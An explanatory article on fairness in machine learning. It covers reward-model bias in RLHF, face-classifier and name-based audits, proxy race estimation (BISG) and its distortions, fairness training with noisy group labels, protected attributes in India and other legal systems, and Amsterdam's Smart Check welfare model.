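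Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that their penalties gave a better balance between length and quality than a simple deduction for length, and that stronger penalties favoured shorter responses. Their experiment does not separate padding from useful detail. A developer could separate them by testing pairs of answers with the same content at different lengths, and pairs in which the longer answer contains an extra necessary step. The developer also needs to check the direction of the bias before correcting it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that, in mathematics, ordinary reward models gave longer answers markedly lower rewards, so a correction that favoured short answers would have increased the bias.

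### Invariance only where the attribute is irrelevant

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) combine work on reward models with the idea that some differences matter in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that were identical except for a person's sex or race, and labelled each pair "invariant" if the answers should be equivalent, "dependent" if they should differ, or "agnostic" if either was acceptable. They applied their penalties only to the invariant pairs.

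A small model fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts without any people in them treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful but also widened the differences between groups. Part of the cause was the reward model, which gave the same response a higher reward when the prompt described a white person or a man.

That bias makes a simple penalty risky. Suppose the reward model adds 2 points to any answer to a man. If men and women get equally good answers, the average reward might be 7 for men and 5 for women, and a penalty on the difference would push the model to give men worse answers. Demir and colleagues therefore take the answers written for men, change the words that refer to sex, and score them as answers to the woman's prompt. In the example, both sets then average 5, so the penalty is zero. They repeat the comparison under the man's prompt.

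Three other language models rated this method best at keeping advice, tone and assumptions about the person's abilities the same. A cruder penalty, which made the model's word-by-word predictions match across the two prompts, did well on multiple-choice fairness tests but much worse on open-ended answers. Reinforcement learning still widened group differences under every method, though more slowly.

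When the training data also included dependent and agnostic pairs, restricting the penalty to invariant pairs preserved the quality of answers that needed the demographic information. But the method depends on the labels. Demir and colleagues developed their labelling policy with domain experts, and annotators must identify the specific content that should differ before labelling a pair dependent. They acknowledge that the labels still reflect contestable views about when sex or race should change an answer.

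## How do fairness audits pick or measure the wrong attribute?

Developers often turn to a fairness method after an audit, which compares a system's errors or decisions across groups. Auditors can find a real gap but blame it on the wrong attribute, as with the gap between men and women that came largely from chest drains. When auditors don't know people's race or sex, they often have to guess it, which puts some people in the wrong group.

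### Skin colour or hair length?

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru audited three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. They used portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavian and African countries. The programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on any other group, and the obvious conclusion was that the programs handled dark skin badly.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested that conclusion in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* and noticed that almost no light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, so skin colour and hair length were correlated. Suppose a classifier mistakes 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women for men, whatever their skin colour. If 70% of the dark-skinned women in a test set have short hair, but only 10% of the light-skinned women do, the error rate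 is 14.6% for dark-skinned women and 3.8% for light-skinned women. An audit by skin colour would report a gap of almost 11 percentage points, even though skin colour has no effect on the classifier's errors.

To separate the two attributes, the researchers needed faces that differed in one and matched in everything else. They used StyleGAN2, a program that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. Annotators rated 5,000 generated faces for perceived gender, skin colour, hair length, age and other attributes, and the researchers used the ratings to learn which changes in the numbers alter each attribute. They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

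The generator did not always produce the intended faces, so annotators rated these faces too, and the researchers treated the ratings as ground truth. The two rounds took about 520,000 ratings. After removing children, teenagers, and faces that looked fake or ambiguous, the researchers were left with 5,335 images.

The researchers also tested two classifiers of their own, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset designed to be more balanced. On a rebuilt version of the parliament portrait set, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the matched faces, errors were more common for women with shorter hair, while changing skin colour had no consistent effect. They then fitted a regression that predicted errors from all the rated attributes together. Gender, facial hair, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects, but the effect of skin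 colour was negligible.

The results from the portraits suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as children, teenagers and possibly older people.

The synthetic faces may have distorted the results. When the researchers lengthened a man's hair, the generator often added a beard, which makes a man easier to recognise. They think this is why long hair did not increase errors for men, so their advice to add long-haired men depends on that explanation, not on a measured effect. When they gave a dark-skinned man a female appearance, the generator tended to add earrings. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. The earrings may have helped the classifiers recognise dark-skinned women, which would have hidden a real effect of skin colour.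 The generator was also trained mostly on white faces. The researchers did not test the commercial programs, so their results cannot show what caused those programs' errors.

The experiment is also narrower than the original audit, because it estimates only the effect of changing a person's skin colour while their hair stays the same. If dark-skinned women in some population wear their hair short more often, a classifier that relies on hair will still make more mistakes about them. The portraits are good evidence about who suffered from the errors in that set of people, although the matched faces are better evidence about what to change.

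### Names that signal more than race

Balakrishnan and colleagues cite *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), a field experiment on labour-market discrimination, as a model. In an audit of this kind, researchers send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Because the researchers assign the names, the applicants' qualifications cannot explain a difference in responses. But a name can suggest social class or age as well as race, so the experiment isolates the effect of the name, which may not be the effect of race.

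Suppose an employer ignores race but invites 12% of applicants whose names suggest a well-off family and 8% of the others. If 80% of the White-sounding names in an audit suggest a well-off family, but only 30% of the Black-sounding names do, the employer invites 11.2% of applicants with White-sounding names and 9.2% of those with Black-sounding names. The auditor would report a two-point racial gap, although the difference comes from the family wealth the names suggest. A test of a language model that changes only the name in a prompt has the same weakness.

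As with the sets of matched faces, researchers can separate the attributes by asking people what race and class each name suggests, then choosing names for all four combinations. As with hair length, this changes the explanation for the harm but doesn't remove it. An employer who dislikes names that sound working-class will still reject Black applicants at a higher rate if they are more likely to have such names.

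### Guessing race from a name and an address

In these experiments, the researchers chose the attribute that each face or name was meant to show. Auditors of real decisions often have no record of race at all. The usual substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the method behind the CFPB's estimates for auto lenders. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname, and updates that with the person's address by Bayes' rule:

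P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / the sum of the same product over all races.

P(area | race) is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. The table shows this calculation for an invented borrower, using invented census figures.

| Group | Share of people with her surname | Share of the group living in her area | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
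| Black | 50% | 0.04% | 0.0200% | 78% |
| White | 45% | 0.01% | 0.0045% | 18% |
| Hispanic | 5% | 0.02% | 0.0010% | 4% |

If she moved to an area where 0.01% of Black people and 0.04% of White people live, with the Hispanic share unchanged, the probability that she is Black would fall to 21%. A later version of the method, BIFSG, also multiplies by the share of each group with the person's first name. If 0.2% of Black people, 0.4% of White people and 0.1% of Hispanic people have her first name, the probability at her original address falls from 78% to 68%.

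The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. This is often false, since relatives with the same surname may live near each other. A more serious problem for audits is that an address also predicts income, which affects many of the decisions auditors want to check.

### Why a cut-off distorts the gap

An auditor has to turn these probabilities into groups, commonly by assigning everyone whose probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, and leaving out the rest. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) uses an example of two neighbourhoods to show how this distorts the result.

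Suppose a lender serves two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poorer one has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know applicants' groups might assign each person to whichever group makes up more than 50% of their neighbourhood. The auditor would then measure a gap of 100 points, because the 30 approved applicants from the disadvantaged group would be counted as advantaged and the 30 rejected applicants from the advantaged group would be counted as disadvantaged.

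Chen and colleagues propose a weighted estimate that counts each person partly in each group. An applicant from the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in the advantaged group and 0.3 in the other. In this example, this estimate gives the correct gap of 40 points. The table adds their second example and two invented variations, all with the same neighbourhoods. Each pair of approval rates lists the advantaged group first.

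| Approval rates, richer area | Approval rates, poorer area | True gap | Gap with cut-off | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| 80%, 40% | 80%, 40% | 40 | 16 | 6 |

The cut-off exaggerates the gap when approval depends mainly on the neighbourhood. In the bottom row, the lender discriminates by race in the same way everywhere, and the cut-off understates the gap by more than half. The weighted estimate is correct only if neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their race. It is too small when a lender favours the advantaged group among neighbours, which is the discrimination auditors most need to detect.

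Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. They guessed each applicant's race from the census tract alone. The cut-off method exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants who lived where their own group predominated were approved less often than those elsewhere. The weighted method underestimated the gaps.

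Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse, even though it kept only the confident guesses. The share of applicants left out rose from 6.5% to 63%, and those who remained came from the most segregated areas. The lower cut-off gave smaller errors in these data because two opposite errors happened to offset each other, so the results don't show that a low cut-off is reliable.

### Car insurance in North Carolina

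Regulators and companies often measure the gap with a regression so they can adjust for factors such as age. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested how using guessed race affects the regression. They used records of 1,851,858 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, and guessed each voter's race from first name, surname and address. They then assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance price for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code.

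The guesses were right for 81% of voters overall, but their accuracy varied widely between groups.

| Self-reported race | Voters | Guessed correctly | Guessed to be White |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79.5% | 13.2% |
| Black | 433,825 | 64.7% | 32.3% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 56.9% | 20.8% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13.4% | 41.5% |

Xin and colleagues report 73.9% accuracy for Black voters, but that figure is the share of voters classified as Black who were Black. The method missed more than a third of Black voters and classified almost a third of all Black voters as White. They also describe the errors between Black and White voters as comparatively balanced, although the method classified 140,072 Black voters as White and only 82,036 White voters as Black.

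The errors also followed a geographical pattern. The guesses undercounted Black voters by an average of 541 per ZIP code. But for every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond what its size would predict, the guessed number rose by about 122. (The paper defines this error with the opposite sign, but its totals fit only this reading.) The guesses therefore made the ZIP codes look more segregated than they were.

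The next table shows how much more each group paid than White drivers, in dollars per month. The middle column uses the average price for each person's reported race instead of that person's own price, which isolates the effect of mixing the groups.

| Group | Reported race | Guessed race, mixing only | Guessed race, actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
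| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Mixing always shrinks the gaps here. White people make up 21.6% of those guessed to be Black, so that group's average falls to $2.08 above the true White average. Black people make up 10.7% of those guessed to be White, which helps raise that group's average by $0.37. The gap between the guessed groups is therefore $1.71, compared with a true gap of $2.66.

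With actual prices, however, the measured gap for Black drivers was 29% too large. Prices were higher in ZIP codes with more Black residents, and in these data neighbours of the same age and sex paid the same whatever their race. The method tends to classify White residents of mostly Black areas as Black, and Black residents of mostly White areas as White. Both errors widen the measured gap, as in the example of the two neighbourhoods, and here they outweighed the effect of mixing.

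Using guessed race still distorted the gap for Black drivers after adjusting for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment. The adjusted gap was $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with guessed race. For the other groups, the two adjusted figures differed by about 5% or less.

The study's design probably makes exaggerated gaps more likely, because race could affect its prices only through ZIP code, age and sex. Real insurers also use driving records and credit histories, which can differ between neighbours, so mixing the racial groups might matter more in their prices. The study mainly shows that guessed race can make a gap look too large or too small, and that high overall accuracy doesn't reveal which. A 2023 draft rule in Colorado would have required life insurers to guess race in this way and investigate further if a gap was statistically significant and above a set size. Under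 such a rule, an inflated gap could lead insurers to search for a discriminatory variable that doesn't exist, and a diluted one could let a real problem go unnoticed.

### Who sees an advertisement?

Guessing race causes a different problem when auditors study how social media platforms distribute ads. Auditors run two ads at the same time for the same audience, such as a neutral ad and a job ad that they suspect the platform will show less often to Black users. Competition from other advertisers and differences in who is online should affect both ads alike. If Black users make up a smaller share of the job ad's viewers than of the neutral ad's, the platform's algorithm is the likely cause. The platform reports only totals, so the auditors cannot check the race of individual viewers.

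*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) proves that wrong guesses about race make this kind of skew look smaller if the algorithm responds to users' true race rather than the guesses. The paper estimates the error rates on 100,000 North Carolina voters. With a 50% cut-off, which Meta also uses in a system meant to reduce bias in its ads, 47% of the people guessed to be Black were White, and 14% of those guessed to be White were Black.

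Suppose an audience contains 5,000 people guessed to be Black and 5,000 guessed to be White, with these error rates and nobody from other groups. The platform shows the neutral ad to 6.5% of everyone, but the job ad to 5.2% of Black users and 7.8% of White users. With correct labels, Black users would make up 50% of the neutral ad's viewers and 40% of the job ad's, a skew of 10 points. With guessed labels, the job ad reaches 6.4% of the "Black" half and 7.4% of the "White" half, so the measured skew is only 3.7 points. Each ad has roughly 650 to 700 viewers, too few to distinguish 3.7 points from chance. In simulations with an audience of this size, Imana and colleagues found that guessed labels hid skews in which delivery to Black users was about 8% to 26% below the normal rate.

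They propose a correction. In the example, the auditors know that the "Black" half is 53% Black and 47% White, and that the "White" half is 14% Black and 86% White. That gives two equations for the two unknown delivery rates:

0.53 × B + 0.47 × W = 6.42%
0.14 × B + 0.86 × W = 7.44%

The solution is B = 5.2% and W = 7.8%, the true rates. Imana and colleagues report that tests on corrected figures detect skews that tests on uncorrected figures miss.

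The correction improves the estimate of the skew's size, but it is doubtful that it makes skew easier to detect. In the example, it divides the difference between the two halves by 0.39, which enlarges chance variation by the same factor as the skew. The researchers' test treats the corrected counts as direct observations, so it can mistake this enlarged variation for skew. They acknowledge correcting only for the expected error, not for its variability. A larger audience or more accurate labels are more reliable ways to detect a small skew. In their simulations, both reduced the range of skews that the uncorrected test missed.

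Whether errors in the guessed labels hide skew also depends on how the platform works. If its algorithm responded to neighbourhood instead of race, people's addresses would influence both the guesses and who saw the ad. The guessed labels could then exaggerate the skew, as they did with the price gap in North Carolina.

### Training a model on guessed groups

A developer who closes a gap between guessed groups may leave a large gap between the real ones. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and 30% of each group is mislabelled as the other. The lender approves 60 people with each label, so the labelled groups satisfy demographic parity. The table shows one way the real groups' approval rates could still differ.

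| Label | Approved, truly A | Approved, truly B | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (70 truly A, 30 truly B) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B (30 truly A, 70 truly B) | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The lender has approved 90% of group A and 30% of group B.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that the violation in this example is the largest possible for its rate of wrong labels. If each labelled group is the same size as the true group, and a fraction γ of the true group has the wrong label, the fairness target for that group is violated by at most γ. Here γ is 0.3, and both groups' approval rates are exactly 30 points from the overall rate of 60%. With the error rate for Black voters in North Carolina, a limit of this kind would be about 35 points, which is too loose to be reassuring.

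Two proposed methods train a model to be fair to the true groups. The first, which is related to group DRO, requires the model to meet the fairness target for every possible group whose data differ from the labelled group's by at most γ. The second uses an additional dataset with both true and guessed labels, which shows how often each guess is right. It then requires the model to be fair under the worst assignment of people to true groups that agrees with those rates. Neither guarantee requires the labelling errors to be random.

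Wang and colleagues tested the two new methods on the Adult dataset, with race as the attribute, and on data from 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, with level of education. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the group labels with wrong ones. A model trained to be fair to the wrongly labelled groups kept a low error rate, but its fairness violations for the true groups grew as more labels were wrong. Both new methods met the fairness target for the true groups on average at every noise level, but they made more errors, and the method based on DRO generally made the most.

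Their strongest guarantee applies to an idealised algorithm that may be too slow to run, and the version they tested lacks that guarantee. The error rates must also be right for the population being studied. A developer who estimates them from voters and applies them to loan applicants has no guarantee if the guesses are less accurate for applicants. Because the researchers chose at random which labels to make wrong, the experiments don't show how well the methods handle the geographical errors found in North Carolina.

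Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, make a stronger assumption. They suppose that each person's label is wrong with a known probability that depends only on the person's true group. The developer can then work backwards from the recorded counts, much as in the ad correction. Suppose 30% of group 0 carry the label 1, 10% of group 1 carry the label 0, and a model approves 34 people with label 0 and 66 with label 1. The estimated number of approved people who truly belong to group 0 is

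(0.9 × 34 − 0.1 × 66) / (1 − 0.3 − 0.1) = 24 / 0.6 = 40.

Their method applies the fairness rule to these corrected numbers. They prove that, with enough data, the resulting model almost certainly has a training loss no higher than the best fair model's and comes close to the fairness target.

The theorem can require a great deal of data. The bound weakens as the labels get noisier, because the denominator shrinks. Suppose the error rates are those above and the approved members of each group make up at least 10% of the data. Even if the developer accepts a ratio between the groups' approval rates that is 0.3 below the target, the formula becomes informative only with more than a billion examples, while the Adult dataset has 48,842. The method may work with far less data, but the evidence for that comes from experiments, not the theorem.

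Celis and colleagues tested it on the Adult dataset with these error rates, using sex as the protected attribute. The fairness ratio in the table is the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates.

| Training | Accuracy | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 80% | 0.31 |
| Fairness rule on the noisy labels | 76% | 0.68 |
| Corrected rule, target 0.7 | 77% | 0.74 |
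| Corrected rule, target 0.9 | 76% | 0.85 |

The correction improved the ratio, but only 24% of people in the Adult dataset have high incomes, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone would also be 76% accurate. The paper also says the researchers measured fairness on a noisy version of the test data, so the ratios may not hold for the true groups.

This correction is hard to use with guessed race mainly because it assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's race. BISG makes different mistakes in different neighbourhoods, so that assumption fails. Alloula and colleagues found that some methods still helped when half of the group labels were replaced, but those errors were random. If wrong labels correlate with income or loan approval, subtracting an average error rate can leave a bias or create a new one.

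### What guessed race can still establish

The main argument for using guessed race is that companies often couldn't run an audit without it. Andrus and Villeneuve explain in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* why companies guess. Asking people gives the most accurate answers, but many don't reply, and in some fields the law forbids asking even though it lets companies test for discrimination. Paying staff to label people is too expensive for large datasets. Guessing is cheap and covers nearly everyone, but it carries the greatest risk of error, and people have no say in how a company classifies them. Without any data on race, a company may learn about discrimination only when its victims complain.

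Audits that use guessed race have also led to remedies. The CFPB's analysis supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over the prices minority borrowers paid for auto loans. Critics said BISG exaggerates gaps, and the mortgage results give them some support. But an audit can overstate a gap that does exist. Imana and colleagues describe a 2022 study of Uber users by Rieke and colleagues, in which guessed race overstated some racial gaps and understated others but could still be useful for finding their direction.

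*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) suggests reporting every gap between racial groups that the data allow, instead of a single number. The auditor has one dataset with decisions, surnames and addresses, and another with the racial make-up of each surname and area. Because neither dataset links decisions to race, many different gaps fit the data equally well, except in special cases, and any single estimate depends on an assumption the auditor cannot check.

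An auditor can work out the limits for the lender that approved 80% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group in both neighbourhoods. The auditor sees only that 68 of 100 applicants in the richer area got loans, and 52 of 100 in the poorer area. At one extreme, all 68 successful applicants in the richer area and 30 of the 52 in the poorer area belong to the advantaged group, so the lender approved 98% of that group and 22% of the other. At the other extreme, the disadvantaged group gets as many of the loans as possible, so the lender approved 82% of that group and 38% of the advantaged group. The true gap is 40 points, but the data are consistent with anything from 76 points in favour of the advantaged group to 44 points against it, so the auditor cannot tell which group the lender favours.

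The limits can also be narrow. When the lender approved everyone in the richer area and nobody in the poorer one, only a gap of 40 points fits the data. More accurate guesses about group membership also narrow the limits. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group, the lender that discriminates everywhere would approve 78 applicants in one area and 42 in the other, and the gap would be between 26 and 46 points. The auditor could then conclude that the lender approved the advantaged group more often, without assuming anything about how it treats neighbours. Kallus and colleagues also show how to allow for sampling error and how further assumptions can narrow the range.

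The limits are still valid only if the second dataset matches the racial make-up of applicants with a given surname and address. If Black residents of an area apply for loans less often than their White neighbours, census figures will overstate the number of Black applicants, and the true gap may fall outside the reported range.

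## Do protected categories and fairness fixes hold in a new place?

Auditors who guess people's race in the United States know which groups to compare because the census provides a standard list. In another country, that list may leave out the people who face the most discrimination. A fairness correction can also fail when the protected attribute stays the same, because the patients at a second hospital or next year's welfare applicants may differ from the people the developer tested it on.

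### Protected grounds in three legal systems

Anti-discrimination laws share a few grounds, such as race, sex and religion, and differ on many others. The table compares the rules on employment.

| Attribute | United States (federal law) | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sex, religion | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Caste | Not named | Not named, sometimes covered as ethnic origin | Named |
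| Age | Protected from 40 | Protected at any age | Not named |
| Disability | Protected | Protected | Protected by a separate 2016 statute |
| Sexual orientation | Covered as part of sex | Named | Covered as part of sex |
| Place of birth within the country | Not named | Not named | Named |

The Indian column comes mostly from Articles 15 and 16 of the Constitution. Article 16 covers public employment, while the US and UK statutes also bind private employers.

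Even when two countries protect the same attribute, their audits may need to code it differently. An age column with two values, "under 40" and "40 or over", suits a US employment audit. Suppose a British employer uses the same column, and its hiring model rejects most applicants in their early twenties but favours those in their thirties. The rejections and the favouritism can cancel out within the under-40 group, so the audit could show no gap even though British law protects the rejected applicants.

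### Caste and religion in India

For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. They listed seven attributes that a fairness audit in India might need to cover: caste, gender, religion, disability, class, ethnicity, and gender identity and sexual orientation. Most fairness research had concentrated on race and gender. Only a handful of the 138 papers published at a leading fairness conference in 2019 and 2020 mentioned a non-Western country.

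Caste is a ranked social identity that people inherit at birth. Dalits, whom the caste system places below every caste, make up about 17% of India's population, and Adivasis, the indigenous peoples, about 8%. The India Forum (2026) describes how a hiring model can learn to favour upper-caste applicants. Companies have mostly hired and promoted graduates of elite colleges, and upper-caste candidates are overrepresented among the employees recorded as successful. A model trained on those records recommends more people like them.

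An audit that uses an imported list of protected attributes would miss caste bias if the list omits caste. Suppose a model shortlists 40% of upper-caste applicants and 10% of Dalit applicants. Each caste group has equal numbers of men and women, and the model treats them alike. A comparison by sex would show no gap, and balancing the data by sex would leave the 30-point caste gap in place.

Religion is on the US list too, but different variables reveal it in India. Sambasivan and colleagues mention names, neighbourhoods, clothing, and spending on beef or pork. Postal codes and skin tone are weaker guides to group membership in India than in the United States. US postal codes often separate racial groups because of past segregation, whereas many Indian ones contain both slums and expensive houses. The meaning of a proxy can also vary within India. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a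 nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village.

Recorded group labels can also be wrong for local reasons. One interviewee found that women often took out and repaid loans in male relatives' names because they expected credit scoring to disadvantage women. A lender that compared repayment by recorded sex would attribute those women's repayments to men. In household surveys, the head of the household, usually a man, often answers for the women, and his answers are recorded as theirs.

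Countries also differ in how they remedy discrimination. India's Constitution permits reservations, which are quotas for Dalits, Adivasis and other groups in areas such as education and public employment. A model can satisfy equalized odds and still select too few people to fill a quota. Sambasivan and colleagues suggest reservations as a basis for Indian fairness methods, but they warn that adapting the model alone can be "window dressing" if the affected communities have no way to challenge its decisions.

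Their interviews show which attributes local experts consider important, but don't measure how often Indian systems discriminate by caste. Their list also isn't final, since *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022), which builds on it to study language models, treats region as a separate attribute.

### Variation inside a category

Even the right protected attribute can be recorded in categories that are too broad. US hospitals typically record both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian", although diabetes is nearly twice as common in Indian patients. Suppose a model detects disease in 80% of White patients who have it, 90% of Chinese patients who have it and 70% of Indian patients who have it, and the two Asian groups have equal numbers of sick patients. The average for Asian patients is also 80%, so an audit by broad category shows no gap and a fairness method has nothing to correct.

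Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, measured how much such averages hide. They used data from 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital where patients could choose either a broad racial group or a more specific one. They trained models to predict three outcomes: hospitalisation, intensive care or death, and a return visit within three days. They assessed the predictions for each outcome with four measures, including the rates of missed cases and false alarms.

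The four broad groups contain 26 narrower ones. In 9 of the 12 comparisons, model performance varied more within the broad groups, on average, than between them. For example, the hospital's categories count Brazilians as White, but the models performed significantly worse for Brazilians than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes.

Small groups vary more by chance, which could exaggerate this result. To check, the researchers reduced the broad groups to about the size of the narrower ones and found the same pattern. Differences in group size also did not explain most of the variation in performance. The narrower groups differed in their symptoms, in how often each outcome occurred, and in how well a given symptom predicted an outcome. But all the data came from one hospital. In addition, 92% of White patients and 83% of Black patients gave only a broad category, which hides much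 of the variation within those groups.

Finer categories also make each estimate less certain. The data include 779 visits by Cuban patients, and about 3% of all visits led to a return within three days. At that rate, Cuban patients would account for about 23 returns. If a model missed half of them, the margin of error on that miss rate would be about plus or minus 20 percentage points.

Alloula and colleagues found that dividing the mitigation groups more finely made little difference, so the case for narrow categories is stronger for finding harm than for correcting it.

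### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Which features count as spurious also depends on judgement. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) examined 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition. Most judged a correlation by what happens when a model relies on it.

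| Reason for objecting to a correlation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It fails on new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Using it can cause harm | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

(Some papers gave more than one reason.)

The metal tokens on chest X-rays fail all of these tests. Other features pass some and fail others. Bright nights predict high tides because the moon affects both. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense but reliable enough to use. Mentions of minority groups predict online abuse because people abuse those groups, but a filter that relies on such mentions will delete harmless posts.

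More data cannot settle these disagreements. A second dataset can show that a correlation fails in another population, but the developer still has to decide whether that population matters. No correlation holds in every conceivable population, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which populations they have in mind. Using a feature can also be harmful in some places but not others. A surname that reveals little about social status in one country may reveal caste in another, even if it predicts the label equally well in both.

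The counts come from classifying the wording of published papers, which required judgement. They show how researchers justify the term, but they don't show that the causal definition is wrong. A developer who knows the causal graph can still use that definition, but must decide separately whether using a causal feature is fair.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a fairness correction on real welfare applicants and released unusually detailed information about the results. The city's caseworkers screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, investigators found no wrongdoing in more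 than half of these cases. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city wanted it to send fewer people to investigators and to find errors in a larger share of the cases it sent.

Amsterdam's welfare fraud model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with these data. The labels depended partly on subjective judgements about whether a case had deserved investigation. More than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving it, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

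The city chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. This spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly, but whether a model counts as fair can depend on the measure used. The table shows the original model's results by citizenship.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
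| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows one for Dutch applicants, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

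The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. On the city's measure, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared.

Full-time parents who did not need investigation were already more likely to be flagged than other applicants who did not need it, and the correction widened this gap. It also substantially widened the gap in the last row of the table. When groups differ in how often they need investigation, an imperfect model generally cannot equalize all of these measures at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in calling such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed whenever groups differ in this way.

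A council of welfare recipients and advocates called on the city to abandon the plan in March 2022. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave bias against migrant women. The city went ahead with the plan. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, it stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

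In the 2023 pilot, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. (The register says the pilot ran from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports says June to August.) The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. In November 2023, the city announced that it was ending the project. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

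### Why did the bias change direction?

The published evidence doesn't show the cause. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off for flagging was too low, which is plausible given how many training cases had deserved investigation. A low cut-off could explain the extra investigations, but it doesn't explain why the errors shifted towards women and Dutch nationals.

Reweighting could easily explain the change in bias by nationality, since it deliberately moved the model in that direction. It is a less convincing explanation for the change in bias by sex, because the city did not reweight by sex and Lighthouse Reports found that men were still at a disadvantage after the correction. That bias reversed only when the city used the corrected model on new applications.

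The applicants may have changed between 2021 and 2023. Investigators may also have applied different standards, which could affect the measured error rates because a flag counts as wrong only if an investigator later clears the applicant. If investigators were more willing to clear women, the measured error rate for women would rise even if the model had treated both sexes alike.

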